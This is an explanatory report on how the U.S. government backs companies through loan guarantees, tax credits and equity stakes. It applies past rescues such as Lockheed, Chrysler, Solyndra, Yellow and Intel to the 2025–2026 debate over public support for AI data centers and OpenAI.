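The government can help a company in several ways, which differ in when the public pays and whether the public shares in any success. Some deals include a warrant, a right to buy the company's shares later at a price agreed in advance.

| Form | What the government does | When the public pays | Public share of any gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay a lender if the borrower does not | Only if the borrower defaults | Fees, plus any warrants |
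| Direct loan | Lends the money itself | At once, with repayment later if all goes well | Interest, plus any warrants |
| Tax credit | Lets a company subtract part of its spending from its tax bill | When the company claims it, even if the project later fails | None beyond ordinary taxes |
| Purchase commitment | Agrees to buy a product, such as computing time | Usually on delivery | None, but it gets the product |
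| Equity stake | Becomes a part owner | When it acquires the shares | A full share of gains and losses |
| Bailout | Helps a company already in trouble, by any of these means | During the crisis or after it | Depends on the terms |
| Implicit guarantee | Promises nothing, though investors expect a rescue | Only if it does step in | None, since it can't charge for a promise it has not made |

A purchase commitment also moves risk to the public, although it looks more like ordinary business than any other kind of backstop. If the government agrees to buy computing time at a fixed price for ten years and the market price halves, the public bears the loss.

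Part ownership gives the government the clearest chance of a profit, but it can also lead to a loss. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company, then lost roughly $10 billion when it sold the shares (Fortune, 2025).

An implicit guarantee is the hardest to measure because nobody has signed anything. The law professor Cheryl Block's *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (1992) quotes a 1991 report by Congress's auditors on companies such as Fannie Mae, which Congress had created to support mortgage lending. The government had no legal duty to protect these companies' creditors, but the creditors behaved as if it did. They were right in 2008, when the government rescued Fannie Mae. Matt Calkins, chief executive of the software company Appian, suspects OpenAI of seeking similar protection by signing large deals with so many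 partners that none of them could bear its failure. The deals also have ordinary commercial purposes, so they don't prove that motive, but they could provide such protection whatever OpenAI intended.

### Open and hidden bailouts

Block defines a bailout as government help intended to keep companies in financial distress from failing. The help counts as a bailout even if it doesn't work or ends up costing the government nothing. Its purpose distinguishes it from other subsidies. An incentive, such as a tax credit for research, rewards a company for doing something and is often available whether or not the company is in distress.

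She calls a bailout overt if the help is explicit, usually a loan, a guarantee or a direct payment. A covert bailout works through special tax breaks, looser rules or protection from foreign competition. In 1981, for example, Congress gave the steel industry extra time to meet clean air standards because steel companies were in trouble. Taxpayers weren't charged for this, but people living near the mills breathed dirtier air for longer.

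The label can be hard to apply, as another measure from 1981 shows. Companies may deduct the declining value of their equipment from taxable profits, but a company losing money has no profits to deduct it from. Under new "safe-harbor leasing" rules, such a company could keep its equipment in place but sell it on paper to a profitable company, which used the deductions, and immediately rent it back at a lower cost. Chrysler made such a deal with General Electric's credit company and reported $68.3 million in gains from these transactions over three years.

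Block counts the rules as a bailout, though this is debatable. Companies that were not close to failure could use them as well as Chrysler, and they could encourage investment in new equipment. But they were most useful to companies with losses, and Block cites testimony to Congress that they were part of a program for the failing auto industry. Her view seems right for Chrysler but doubtful for a sound company that had a bad year, although the distinction depends on lawmakers' intent, which they can easily disguise.

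The label "covert bailout" is still useful because it leads people to look for costs that official accounts leave out. *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout* (Block, 2010) calls for the budget to also show rescues made through taxes and regulation. For AI, the label would depend on timing, since a tax credit for data centers is an incentive while their owners are healthy but would be a covert bailout if Congress passed it to keep one of them from collapsing. Amazon's negative free cash flow does not count as distress, because the company is choosing to invest more than it takes in and could cut back.

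### A $10 billion data center with and without a guarantee

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company wants to build a $10 billion data center. Without help, it can borrow $5 billion at 9% interest, and its owners must put in the other $5 billion. With a full government guarantee, it can borrow $8 billion at 6%, so the owners put in only $2 billion. The project then fails, and the land, building and chips sell for $4 billion.

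| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' investment | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Debt | $5 billion at 9% | $8 billion at 6% |
| Interest per year | $450 million | $480 million |
| Owners' loss | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Lenders' loss | $1 billion | $0 |
| Taxpayers' loss | $0 | $4 billion |

The total loss is $6 billion with or without the guarantee. The guarantee only changes who loses the money. It doesn't make the data center more useful or the chips easier to resell. The owners pay an extra $30 million a year in interest to keep $3 billion of their own money out of the project.

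This creates moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will bear the losses. Suppose a successful data center would be worth $13 billion after one year. After repaying the debt with a year's interest, the owners would make a profit of $2.55 billion without the guarantee. With it, they would make $2.52 billion while investing less than half as much.

Without the guarantee, the owners stand to lose $5 billion, so the project is worth trying for them only if the chance of success is above 66%. With the guarantee, the chance need only be above 44%. For everyone taken together, success adds $3 billion and failure destroys $6 billion, so the project makes sense only if the chance of success is more than two in three.

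At even odds, the project has an expected loss of $1.5 billion, so owners would turn it down without a guarantee. With one, they would build it and expect to gain $260 million, while taxpayers could expect to lose $2 billion. Even honest and careful owners would make this choice if they responded to the terms on offer.

A full government guarantee also leaves a bank with little reason to examine the project it is lending to. Without the guarantee, a bank with $1 billion to lose would ask how long the tenant's lease runs and what used chips sell for. The government therefore loses an independent check on the project when it takes on the risk.

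The government can limit this problem by covering only part of the lenders' losses. If it covered 80%, the lenders in this example would lose $800 million and would have reason to be careful. The government can also require owners to invest more of their own money, or charge a fee that rises with the risk. In a model by the economist Javier Bianchi, which the Minneapolis Fed describes, the best bailout policy comes with a tax on debt to discourage companies from borrowing too much. Moral hazard is not always a decisive objection. Block points out that a society that wants new technology may want its investors to take more risk than they would on their own.

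### How the federal budget records the promise

The budget would not show an $8 billion expense for this guarantee. It might show no expense at all.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Treatment of Federal Credit (Direct Loans and Loan Guarantees)*, the budget before fiscal 1992 counted only the cash that moved in a given year. A guarantee therefore appeared to cost nothing until the borrower defaulted, and if the borrower paid a fee, it appeared profitable. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the government instead estimates a guarantee's cost over the whole life of the loan and records it when the lender pays out the money.

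If officials think the data center has a 10% chance of failing, the expected loss is 10% of $4 billion, or $400 million, before adjusting for the timing of payments. If the company pays a fee of 5% of the loan, also $400 million, the recorded cost is about zero. Taxpayers would still lose $3.6 billion if the project failed.

The official method allows for expected defaults but discounts future payments at the interest rates on Treasury debt, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. A private investor would demand a higher return because defaults tend to come in bad times, when losses hurt most. An alternative method, called fair value, includes that extra charge for risk. In *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, estimates that the loans and guarantees the government will issue in 2027 will save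 it $15.3 billion by the official method but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value.

Defenders of the official method say that the government borrows at Treasury rates, so the extra charge for risk is not money it pays to anyone. But taxpayers still bear that risk, and for AI it is unusually concentrated. If demand for compute fell sharply, twenty guaranteed data centers could fail in the same year.

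The interest rates in the example give a rough idea of the guarantee's fair-value cost. Lenders wanted 9% without the guarantee and 6% with it, and a difference of three percentage points on $8 billion is $240 million a year. The true cost would be higher because lenders would charge more than 9% to a company with only $2 billion of its owners' money at stake. A fee that covered the full cost would cancel most of the benefit to the company.

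### When a guarantee is worth giving

Economists generally accept two reasons for a guarantee. One is that a project benefits people who don't pay for it. A secure data center might make the whole country safer, but its owner can't charge the country for that benefit, so private investors will build too few of them. The other is that lenders refuse to finance a sound project, perhaps because they can't judge a new technology or because a panic has stopped all lending. In either case, the guarantee has to get something built that would not otherwise exist, and the benefit has to exceed the expected cost.

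If neither reason applies, a guarantee only moves risk to the public. A high interest rate alone does not show that the market has failed. In the example, lenders ask for 9% because they could lose $1 billion, and an interest rate is supposed to reflect that risk.

In *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (2015), the law professors Casey and Posner studied the rescues of 2008 and 2009 along with earlier ones. They weigh the damage that a failure would do to the wider economy against moral hazard, and also consider the discriminatory effect of helping some companies and not others. That effect matters for AI because a guarantee for one developer makes its data centers cheaper to finance than those of a rival that borrows without one.

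By this test, the part of premise 4 about money is currently false for the largest technology companies, since they are borrowing record amounts. The case is better for a newer company that lenders turn away, unless it would only build data centers that Microsoft or Google would otherwise build.

The security argument holds for some sites, such as a guarded data center for classified models. But the government itself wants such a site, so it could simply contract to buy the computing time. For an ordinary commercial data center, the security benefit depends on premises 1 to 3, which are weak for any single site.

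Anthropic's proposal that the government guarantee loans to makers of electrical transformers is more promising, because a shortage of transformers delays data centers across the industry and many other projects. But cloud companies could remove much of the makers' fear of falling demand by placing firm ten-year orders. If the cloud companies won't take that risk, taxpayers should ask why before taking it on themselves.

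The answer could change quickly if a crash stopped lenders from financing even good projects. The second reason might then apply, and refusing help could prove expensive. In 1970, the government considered a $200 million guarantee for the railroad Penn Central but dropped it amid strong opposition. The railroad went bankrupt, and the government eventually spent about $7 billion on its successor, Conrail. The guarantee might only have postponed this, since Penn Central was losing money on its basic operations. Even so, the case shows that a government can refuse a guarantee and still have to pay if the public can't do without the service.

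### Lockheed and Chrysler

Lockheed, the country's biggest defense contractor, ran short of cash in 1971. According to *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, Lockheed had underestimated the cost of the TriStar, its new passenger jet, and had lost $484 million in contract disputes with the Pentagon. Then Rolls-Royce, which made the TriStar's engines, went into receivership.

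Congress narrowly approved up to $250 million in loan guarantees for Lockheed after what Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle* called frenzied lobbying. Supporters warned that a bankruptcy would eliminate 60,000 jobs and harm national defense. But David Packard, the second-ranking official at the Pentagon, told senators that Lockheed's failure would be "troublesome" but no "disaster" for the military, Time reported. Packard also thought Lockheed would have to sell well over 300 TriStars to break even, while the company projected sales of 265 at most.

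The terms of Lockheed's loan guarantee were fairly strict. A board led by the Treasury secretary could block asset sales and change the company's management, and Lockheed could not pay dividends. Its banks restructured $400 million of credit, and airlines paid $100 million in advance for their planes. Lockheed pledged assets worth $178.7 million in 1975, and the banks agreed to let the government's claims come before theirs, according to GAO's *Implementation of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1977).

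Lockheed gave up the guarantee in October 1977 without defaulting. GAO's *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* records that the government collected $26.5 million in fees and $4.9 million in interest on those fees, and spent $0.9 million on administration. The TriStar was a commercial failure. Lockheed built only 250, so Packard's doubts were justified, but the company's other business was strong enough to survive.

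Chrysler's rescue is a good comparison because national security played only a minor part in it. Chrysler was the only maker of the M-1 tank, but Congress was mainly worried about unemployment. The company had 134,000 workers and lost $1.1 billion in 1979. Congress authorized $1.5 billion in loan guarantees, and Chrysler used $1.2 billion of that.

Congress demanded much more of Chrysler than it had of Lockheed, because Lockheed had looked like a sound company with a temporary cash problem, while it was unclear whether Chrysler could survive. Banks, workers, suppliers, dealers and local governments had to contribute at least $1.43 billion in concessions and new money. A government board had to approve the company's plans and any contract worth $10 million or more. Chrysler also had to give the government warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each.

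Chrysler cut many jobs, returned to profit in 1982 and repaid the loans in 1983, seven years early. Its share price had risen so much that the government sold its warrants back to the company for $311 million. Block calls this a "profitable bailout" but cautions that in both rescues the government "took a gamble and won", accepting a risk that private lenders had declined.

### Sematech and Solyndra

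In 1987, fourteen American chip companies formed Sematech, a research consortium, because Japanese competitors were taking over the market for memory chips. Military advisers worried that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget, and the companies paid the rest. The federal money was a grant, so the government received no shares and was owed no repayment.

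American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s, and Sematech stopped taking federal money after 1996. How much credit Sematech deserves is less clear, because Japanese memory makers were also losing business to South Korean ones, and American companies did well from processors, which were not the main concern in 1987. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that members cut their total research spending after joining, probably because they no longer duplicated each other's work. That saving also gave the companies a good reason to pay for Sematech themselves, as they eventually did.

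Solyndra, a California solar panel maker, is the best-known failure. The Department of Energy guaranteed its $535 million loan in 2009, and officials defended such support partly as a way to compete with China in clean energy. A federal bank supplied the money, so the government was in effect both lender and guarantor.

Solyndra's design saved on silicon, which was expensive at the time. Then silicon prices collapsed and Chinese factories flooded the market with cheap conventional panels. When the company ran short of cash, the department let private lenders who provided $75 million in new loans be repaid before the government. Solyndra still went bankrupt in September 2011, and taxpayers lost most of the roughly $528 million it had drawn. Officials had given Chinese competition as a reason for the guarantee, and that competition was also a large part of why the guarantee lost money.

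The department's lending office also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan with interest in 2013, nine years early. Tesla's shareholders later made large gains, but the government earned only the interest. A lender on these terms needs the interest from many successful loans to cover a single half-billion-dollar loss.

### A trucking company and national security

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, Congress set aside $17 billion for loans to businesses "critical to maintaining national security". The Treasury made only 11 loans, worth $735.9 million, and $700 million of that went to one trucking company, YRC Worldwide, later renamed Yellow.

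The Treasury's main criteria for the loan were a defense contract of the highest priority or a top-secret security clearance. YRC apparently had neither and qualified under a catch-all clause, according to Land Line's *YRC’s $700M Treasury loan scrutinized by oversight commission*. Officials said the company carried 68% of the military's smaller freight shipments. The Congressional Oversight Commission (2021) could not confirm this and put the share at 20% to 40%. The contractor that managed the military's freight thought other truckers could readily absorb the work. The commission also noted that YRC's lobbying spending rose from zero in 2019 to $570,000 in 2020.

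In return for the loan, the Treasury received 29.6% of the company's shares, a first claim on new equipment the company bought with the loan and a third-ranking claim on its existing assets. The Treasury also restricted executive pay, dividends and job cuts. But the *Audit of the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Process* (2023), by the inspector general for pandemic recovery (SIGPR), found that the Treasury approved the loan on July 8, 2020, six days before it finished the written guide for such decisions. By March 2023, the company had paid $54.8 million in interest but repaid just $230 of the principal.

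The Trucker's *Yellow pays back $700M CARES Act loan* reports that about 30,000 people lost their jobs when Yellow shut down that summer. The bankrupt company sold almost $2 billion of real estate and repaid the full $700 million with $151 million in interest, according to Trucking Dive. The loan was a financial success, but it kept the company going for only three years, and the evidence that the military needed the company was poor. Representative French Hill, a member of the commission, had called the loan "a mistake" in 2021, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. He was objecting to the claim about security, so the repayment does not show that he was wrong.

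### The Intel stake

In August 2025, the U.S. government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel, the largest American chipmaker, which had lost nearly $19 billion the year before. The Trump administration called the stake a matter of national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*. Intel said the $8.9 billion for the shares came from grants it had already won but not yet received, including $3.2 billion for secure military chips.

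The government got 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. It has no seat on the board and must usually vote as the board recommends. It also has a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business. In return, the government gave up its rights to reclaim $2.2 billion in earlier grants or share in the profits from them.

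Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, reports that the government's stake in Intel was worth about $61 billion when the shares peaked on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion on November 6. The November value is still 2.75 times what the government paid, though the profit exists only on paper until it sells. The public did better than it would have with plain grants. Much of that improvement came at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, who now own a smaller part of a company that had been promised the money anyway.

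One of them is suing. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), court documents describe a call in which David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on December 10.

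It is too early to say whether the government's stake in Intel serves national security. The shares would be just as valuable if Intel made its profits from factories abroad. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories but does not require it to build more. The government also has a conflict of interest, because it now owns part of a company whose rivals it regulates and buys from.

### What separated the better deals from the worse

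Whether the government got its money back depended heavily on when it was repaid relative to other lenders and on the value of the assets it could sell. At Lockheed, it ranked ahead of the banks and had collateral worth more than the loans outstanding in 1977. Yellow's truck terminals were valuable to other trucking companies. Solyndra's factory was built for a product nobody else made, and the government had agreed to let other lenders be repaid first.

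A data center falls somewhere in between. The land, building and grid connection should keep much of their value, but the chips will not. If the government guaranteed a loan for chips for fifteen years, the collateral would be worth little in the later years, especially if the company failed because demand for compute was weak.

The better deals also required contributions from others with a stake in the company. Chrysler's banks and workers gave up money because they would have lost more in a bankruptcy. Their concessions improved the company's chances and reduced the public's risk. GAO recommends requiring such concessions, along with warrants, because a fee high enough to cover the full risk would drain a struggling company of cash. That reason is weaker for a healthy AI developer, which can afford to pay for the risk or give the public a share of the gains in return for a guarantee.

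Good terms protect the government's money, but they can't create a security benefit. GAO's conditions for a rescue include a clearly established national interest, and the government has a poor record of meeting that condition. It helped Lockheed even though Packard doubted the strongest claims for doing so, and it helped YRC even though the military's own freight contractor contradicted the case for it. Lobbying was heavy in both cases. In a data center deal, the Pentagon could at least say in advance which work it needs done there and why no existing site will do.

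## Requests for public money since 2025

On October 27, 2025, nine days before Sarah Friar used the word "backstop", OpenAI sent the White House a letter listing the public support it wanted. Lehane (2025) addressed it to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

### A tax credit, loans for suppliers and a stockpile

The most expensive item requested was probably a tax credit. The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022, refunds part of the cost of a chip factory. Congress raised it from 25% to 35% in July 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted the credit to also cover AI data centers, AI server production, and grid equipment such as transformers.

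Lehane put the planned investment in Stargate at $500 billion. If all of it qualified, the credit would cost the Treasury $175 billion, more than four times the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act provided for chip factory grants. An actual extension might exclude land or some of the equipment. Companies that owe no tax can take this credit as a cash payment, so it could help a loss-making developer such as OpenAI. But OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity, and the money for that capacity would go first to the companies that own it.

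Lehane asked the government to offer suppliers grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans and loan guarantees. Buyers often waited more than two years for critical equipment, and he thought direct funding could cut the wait for transformers, switchgear and cables to months. He also proposed a government reserve of copper, aluminum, processed rare earths and raw semiconductor materials, modeled on the national oil reserve. The government's purchases would give American producers a reason to expand, and the reserve would steady prices in a shortage.

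Lehane cited China as a reason for some of these requests but not all. He wanted aid for suppliers partly because China distorts the markets for copper, electrical steel and rare earths, and he wanted the reserve partly to reduce dependence on China. He wanted the tax credit to make capital cheaper, reduce risk for early investors and increase private investment. The difference makes sense because China can cut off American factories' supply of rare earths but has no such control over a building in Texas. A stockpile could therefore be a good idea even if premise 3 is false.

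The letter also contains some evidence against premise 4. Lehane wrote that OpenAI was ahead of schedule in securing the full $500 billion for Stargate. Investors already funding a project may not need the Treasury to cover a third of its cost. Only Congress can change the credit, so the White House could not widen it by itself.

### Friar's remark and the retraction

Friar spoke at the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference in California on November 5, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says Bubble-Wary Market Needs More AI ‘Exuberance’* (2025). She thought investors worried too much about a bubble, and she described how government could help pay for chips. KTVZ quotes her as saying, "The backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen". When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", according to Common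 Dreams.

Her reason was commercial. Cheaper loans would help OpenAI keep using the latest chips (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*). Chips lose value quickly, which is a real difficulty for any company that buys them, in any country.

Within hours, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", Quartz reported. She said she had meant that "American strength in technology" would come from building industrial capacity, with government and companies each doing their part (longer quotation in ITPro). Her original remark had been about the cost of borrowing, and she brought up national strength when retracting it.

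David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote the next day, November 6, that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major developers of leading models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. A few hours later, Altman posted a long statement that said "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He added that if OpenAI made mistakes it could not fix, it should fail, and the economy "would be fine", according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*.

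Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that, according to unnamed officials, the administration had no plans to consider a backstop. But Trump's July 2025 order on data centers had listed loan guarantees among the options, and the officials' statement did not revoke that order.

### Guarantees for OpenAI and support for the industry

Altman did not deny that OpenAI had talked to the government about guaranteeing loans for chip factories in the United States, though the company had not formally applied for any financing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025). He considered this part of a national effort to strengthen the chip supply, separate from guarantees for OpenAI itself.

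The distinction between guaranteeing loans for data centers and for chip factories is partly fair. Suppose the government guarantees the loan for a data center that OpenAI rents. If OpenAI stops paying rent and the owner defaults, taxpayers repay the lender. If the government guarantees a chip factory's loan instead, OpenAI can fail without costing taxpayers anything, as long as the factory finds other customers. OpenAI's rivals can buy the chips too, so the guarantee doesn't favor one developer over another. But if demand for AI falls across the industry, the factory and the data centers lose customers together, and taxpayers could have to repay the factory's loan too.

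On November 7 Altman also defended the request for a wider tax credit, which he called "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" in a post quoted in a wire story on LexisNexis. The credit is different, but it isn't cheaper for taxpayers. In the earlier example of a $10 billion data center, the guarantee cost taxpayers $4 billion if the project failed, or an expected $400 million at a 10% chance of failure. A 35% credit on the same data center would cost up to $3.5 billion whether the project succeeded or failed. The guarantee would have a higher expected cost than the full credit only if the chance of failure exceeded 87.5%. Nearly all the outrage was about the guarantee, perhaps because the word "bailout" angers people more than "credit" does.

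Altman's denial is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's submissions to the government in March and May of that year, which supported guarantees and other credit help for data centers. He may have changed his mind, or meant only that OpenAI had no pending application for a particular site.

He did suggest that the government could build and own AI infrastructure itself, provided that the gains also went to the government, according to another wire story on LexisNexis. This would fit the weak version of the domestic buildout argument quite well, since taxpayers would get a secure data center in return for the risk.

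Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked OpenAI under what circumstances it would seek or accept public money, and said she was concerned that it was "laying the groundwork" for guarantees. She also objected to OpenAI's circular deals. On November 18, the Senate Banking Committee published a letter to Sacks and Kratsios complaining that OpenAI wanted to repurpose a tax credit that Congress had passed to bring chip production back to the United States.

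Bort reports that OpenAI then had about $1.4 trillion in commitments to data centers and computing capacity, or about 70 times its annual revenue of about $20 billion. The commitments stretch over many years, though, and revenue was growing fast. America would still have excellent models if OpenAI disappeared, given the five developers Sacks mentions. That doesn't resolve Warren's worry, because another developer would not necessarily take over OpenAI's leases or pay its debts.

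### What AI companies already receive

AI companies were receiving public support well before Friar spoke. The tax law of July 2025 lets a company deduct the full cost of servers and other equipment in the year it starts using them, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. The total deduction is the same, but the company gets it sooner.

For example, a company that buys $10 billion of equipment and pays tax at 21% can save $2.1 billion at once by deducting the full price immediately. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $420 million a year. At an interest rate of 6%, with the first saving today, those savings are worth about $1.875 billion now. The faster deduction is therefore worth about $225 million, or a little over 2% of the price. A company without taxable profits can't use the deduction immediately.

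States give more per dollar the owner spends. More than 30 states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, though they usually require the owner to invest a minimum amount or create a minimum number of jobs. Texas has a state sales tax of 6.25%, so its exemption saves the owner $625 million on the same $10 billion purchase. Owners replace servers after about six years and avoid the tax again if the exemption is still in force.

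| Support | Who can use it | Approximate value for $10 billion of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate federal deduction | Any profitable company that buys equipment | $225 million |
| Sales tax exemption, at the Texas state rate | Data centers that meet the state's conditions | $625 million |
| 35% credit | Chip factories; OpenAI asked to add data centers | $3.5 billion |

The state exemptions have cost far more than lawmakers expected. Virginia gave up $928 million in fiscal 2023, according to the legislature's auditors. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, found in April 2025 that Texas had raised its cost estimate for one fiscal year from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years. The group counted at least ten states losing more than $100 million a year.

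These states cite competition with other states as their reason, and here the evidence supports them. Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment that received the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Most of it would presumably have gone to other states, so the exemptions can be quite effective for Virginia while adding few data centers to the country as a whole. A governor who cancels an exemption risks losing data centers to a state such as Ohio rather than to China.

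Federal energy loans help data centers indirectly. In October 2025 the Department of Energy guaranteed $1.6 billion for a subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines in five states where electricity demand is growing. In November it lent $1 billion to Constellation, which is restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the project would help the country win the AI race. But Constellation had announced the restart, along with a 20-year agreement to sell the plant's power to Microsoft, more than a year before the loan. The loan made the project cheaper but probably did little to decide whether it would go ahead.

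Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in the Wall Street Journal that November that Washington was already bailing out AI companies with public funds and regulatory changes. Most of this help is not a bailout by Block's definition, because the recipients were not in distress. Trucking companies and bakeries can also take the equipment deduction. Many economists dislike sales taxes on business equipment because companies pass the cost on, so a state may have good reasons unrelated to AI for exempting it. West and Kak are right, though, that the absence of a formal backstop is weak evidence of how much public support the industry gets.

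### Proposals for public ownership

In 2026 the discussion moved from guarantees to public ownership stakes. Trump said in June that he would meet AI companies about a "partnership" to give Americans part ownership of them (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to give the public half ownership of the top AI companies. In July OpenAI proposed giving the administration a 5% stake in the company, in talks that The Irish Times described as early (*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026).

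At the $850 billion valuation that Stan gives, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. Half of the company would be worth $425 billion. These are paper values, and nobody could sell so many shares at once without lowering the price.

Altman's stated reason was that the public should share in the gains from AI. Sharing the gains would address the main complaint about guarantees, that the public takes the losses while the owners keep the profits. A gift of shares would cost taxpayers nothing at the start, and if OpenAI failed they would lose only what they had received for free. But officials would then have a reason to keep the share price up. Lenders might conclude that the government would never let OpenAI fail, and charge it less interest than Anthropic or a start-up. A 5% stake could therefore give OpenAI part of the benefit of a formal guarantee.

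Some free-market conservatives object to the government owning any of these companies. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, warned against nationalization and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Owning half the shares, but not 5%, would let the public choose directors and overrule management, a power that attracts Sanders and worries Sacks. Trump, Sacks's former boss, spoke favorably of public stakes, so people on the right disagreed with each other as well as with Sanders.

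None of these plans had a clear legal mechanism in June. China also played little part in the case for them. Shares in OpenAI would entitle the public to a portion of the profits wherever the company put its data centers.

### The exemption for data center bonds

While politicians argued about ownership, the industry got less publicized help from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. A data center owner can borrow by selling bonds that it repays from its tenants' rent, which is called securitization. Banks had sold bonds backed by bad mortgages before the 2008 crisis, so Congress required the sponsors of asset-backed bonds to keep some of the risk, normally 5%, to give them more reason to check the assets behind the bonds.

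The law firm Latham & Watkins asked the SEC's staff on July 23, 2026 to agree that the Dodd-Frank risk retention rule does not cover data center bonds, and the staff agreed six days later. The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention* (2026) explains that the rule covers only assets that pay themselves off, as a mortgage does. A mortgage turns into cash and ceases to exist once the borrower repays it, whereas a data center is still standing after its owner has repaid the bonds.

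Lawyers at Latham gave cost as the practical reason. They told Bloomberg that complying with the rules had been expensive and unnecessary, and had kept some companies out of the market (Trapanick and Carpenter 2026, *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules*). They also argued that owners already keep plenty of risk. The bonds cover at most 70% of a data center's appraised value, so if the building loses a fifth of that value, the owner bears the whole loss.

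This answer is good only while sponsors keep 30% equity in their deals. A securitization lawyer at another firm, Orrick, expects the exemption to help sponsors put less equity into deals over time. Appraisals also tend to be high in a boom. If a data center appraised at $1 billion is worth only $700 million, bonds of $700 million leave the owner with nothing at stake.

Owners sold $15.5 billion of these bonds in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2020 but still a small fraction of all AI-related borrowing. The letter lists buildings, power systems, cooling and land as assets behind the bonds but does not mention chips. It represents only the staff's view and has no legal force. Bonds backed by a mortgage on a data center must still comply with the old rule.

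The exemption costs the Treasury nothing. If the bonds lose money, their buyers bear the loss, and those buyers may include pension funds and insurers. The companies weren't in distress in July, so the exemption wasn't a covert bailout in Block's sense.

Private companies have also been providing guarantees. The Next Web reports that Nvidia is providing $105 billion in guarantees for the buildings of an OpenAI data center in Ohio. OpenAI thus got some of the support Friar had described from a private company instead of the government. But such arrangements make more of the buildout depend on Nvidia, so trouble at Nvidia would now hurt many lenders who never bought its shares.

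### The fall in AI shares

AI shares began to fall in October 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315 on November 5, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about financing and whether AI spending would ever pay off, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the November 3 midterm elections would slow the construction of data centers. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

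The buildout can continue even if share prices fall. Amazon, for example, can lose a quarter of its market value and still pay its contractors. Companies that need to sell new shares or borrow against their prospects are in more danger, since both become harder as prices fall. The case for guarantees would be stronger if the slump lasted and lenders withdrew even from sound projects, but a few bad weeks on the stock market don't establish either.

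### Trump and Nvidia's chief executive

In an October 27, 2025 letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI asked the government to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chipmaking, to AI data centers, server producers and grid components. The letter cited competition with China, noting that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said a federal "backstop" could help finance AI infrastructure, but she later said the company was not seeking one. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers, and White House AI adviser David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

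Trump wanted Huang reinstated and called into a meeting of Nvidia's board on Sunday, November 22, while Vice President JD Vance worked to overcome the directors' doubts, according to *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026). The board voted unanimously the next morning to reinstate Huang. Trump said that officials had nothing to show that Huang had broken the law, and that they saw no threat to national security in having him back, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). He also wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls.

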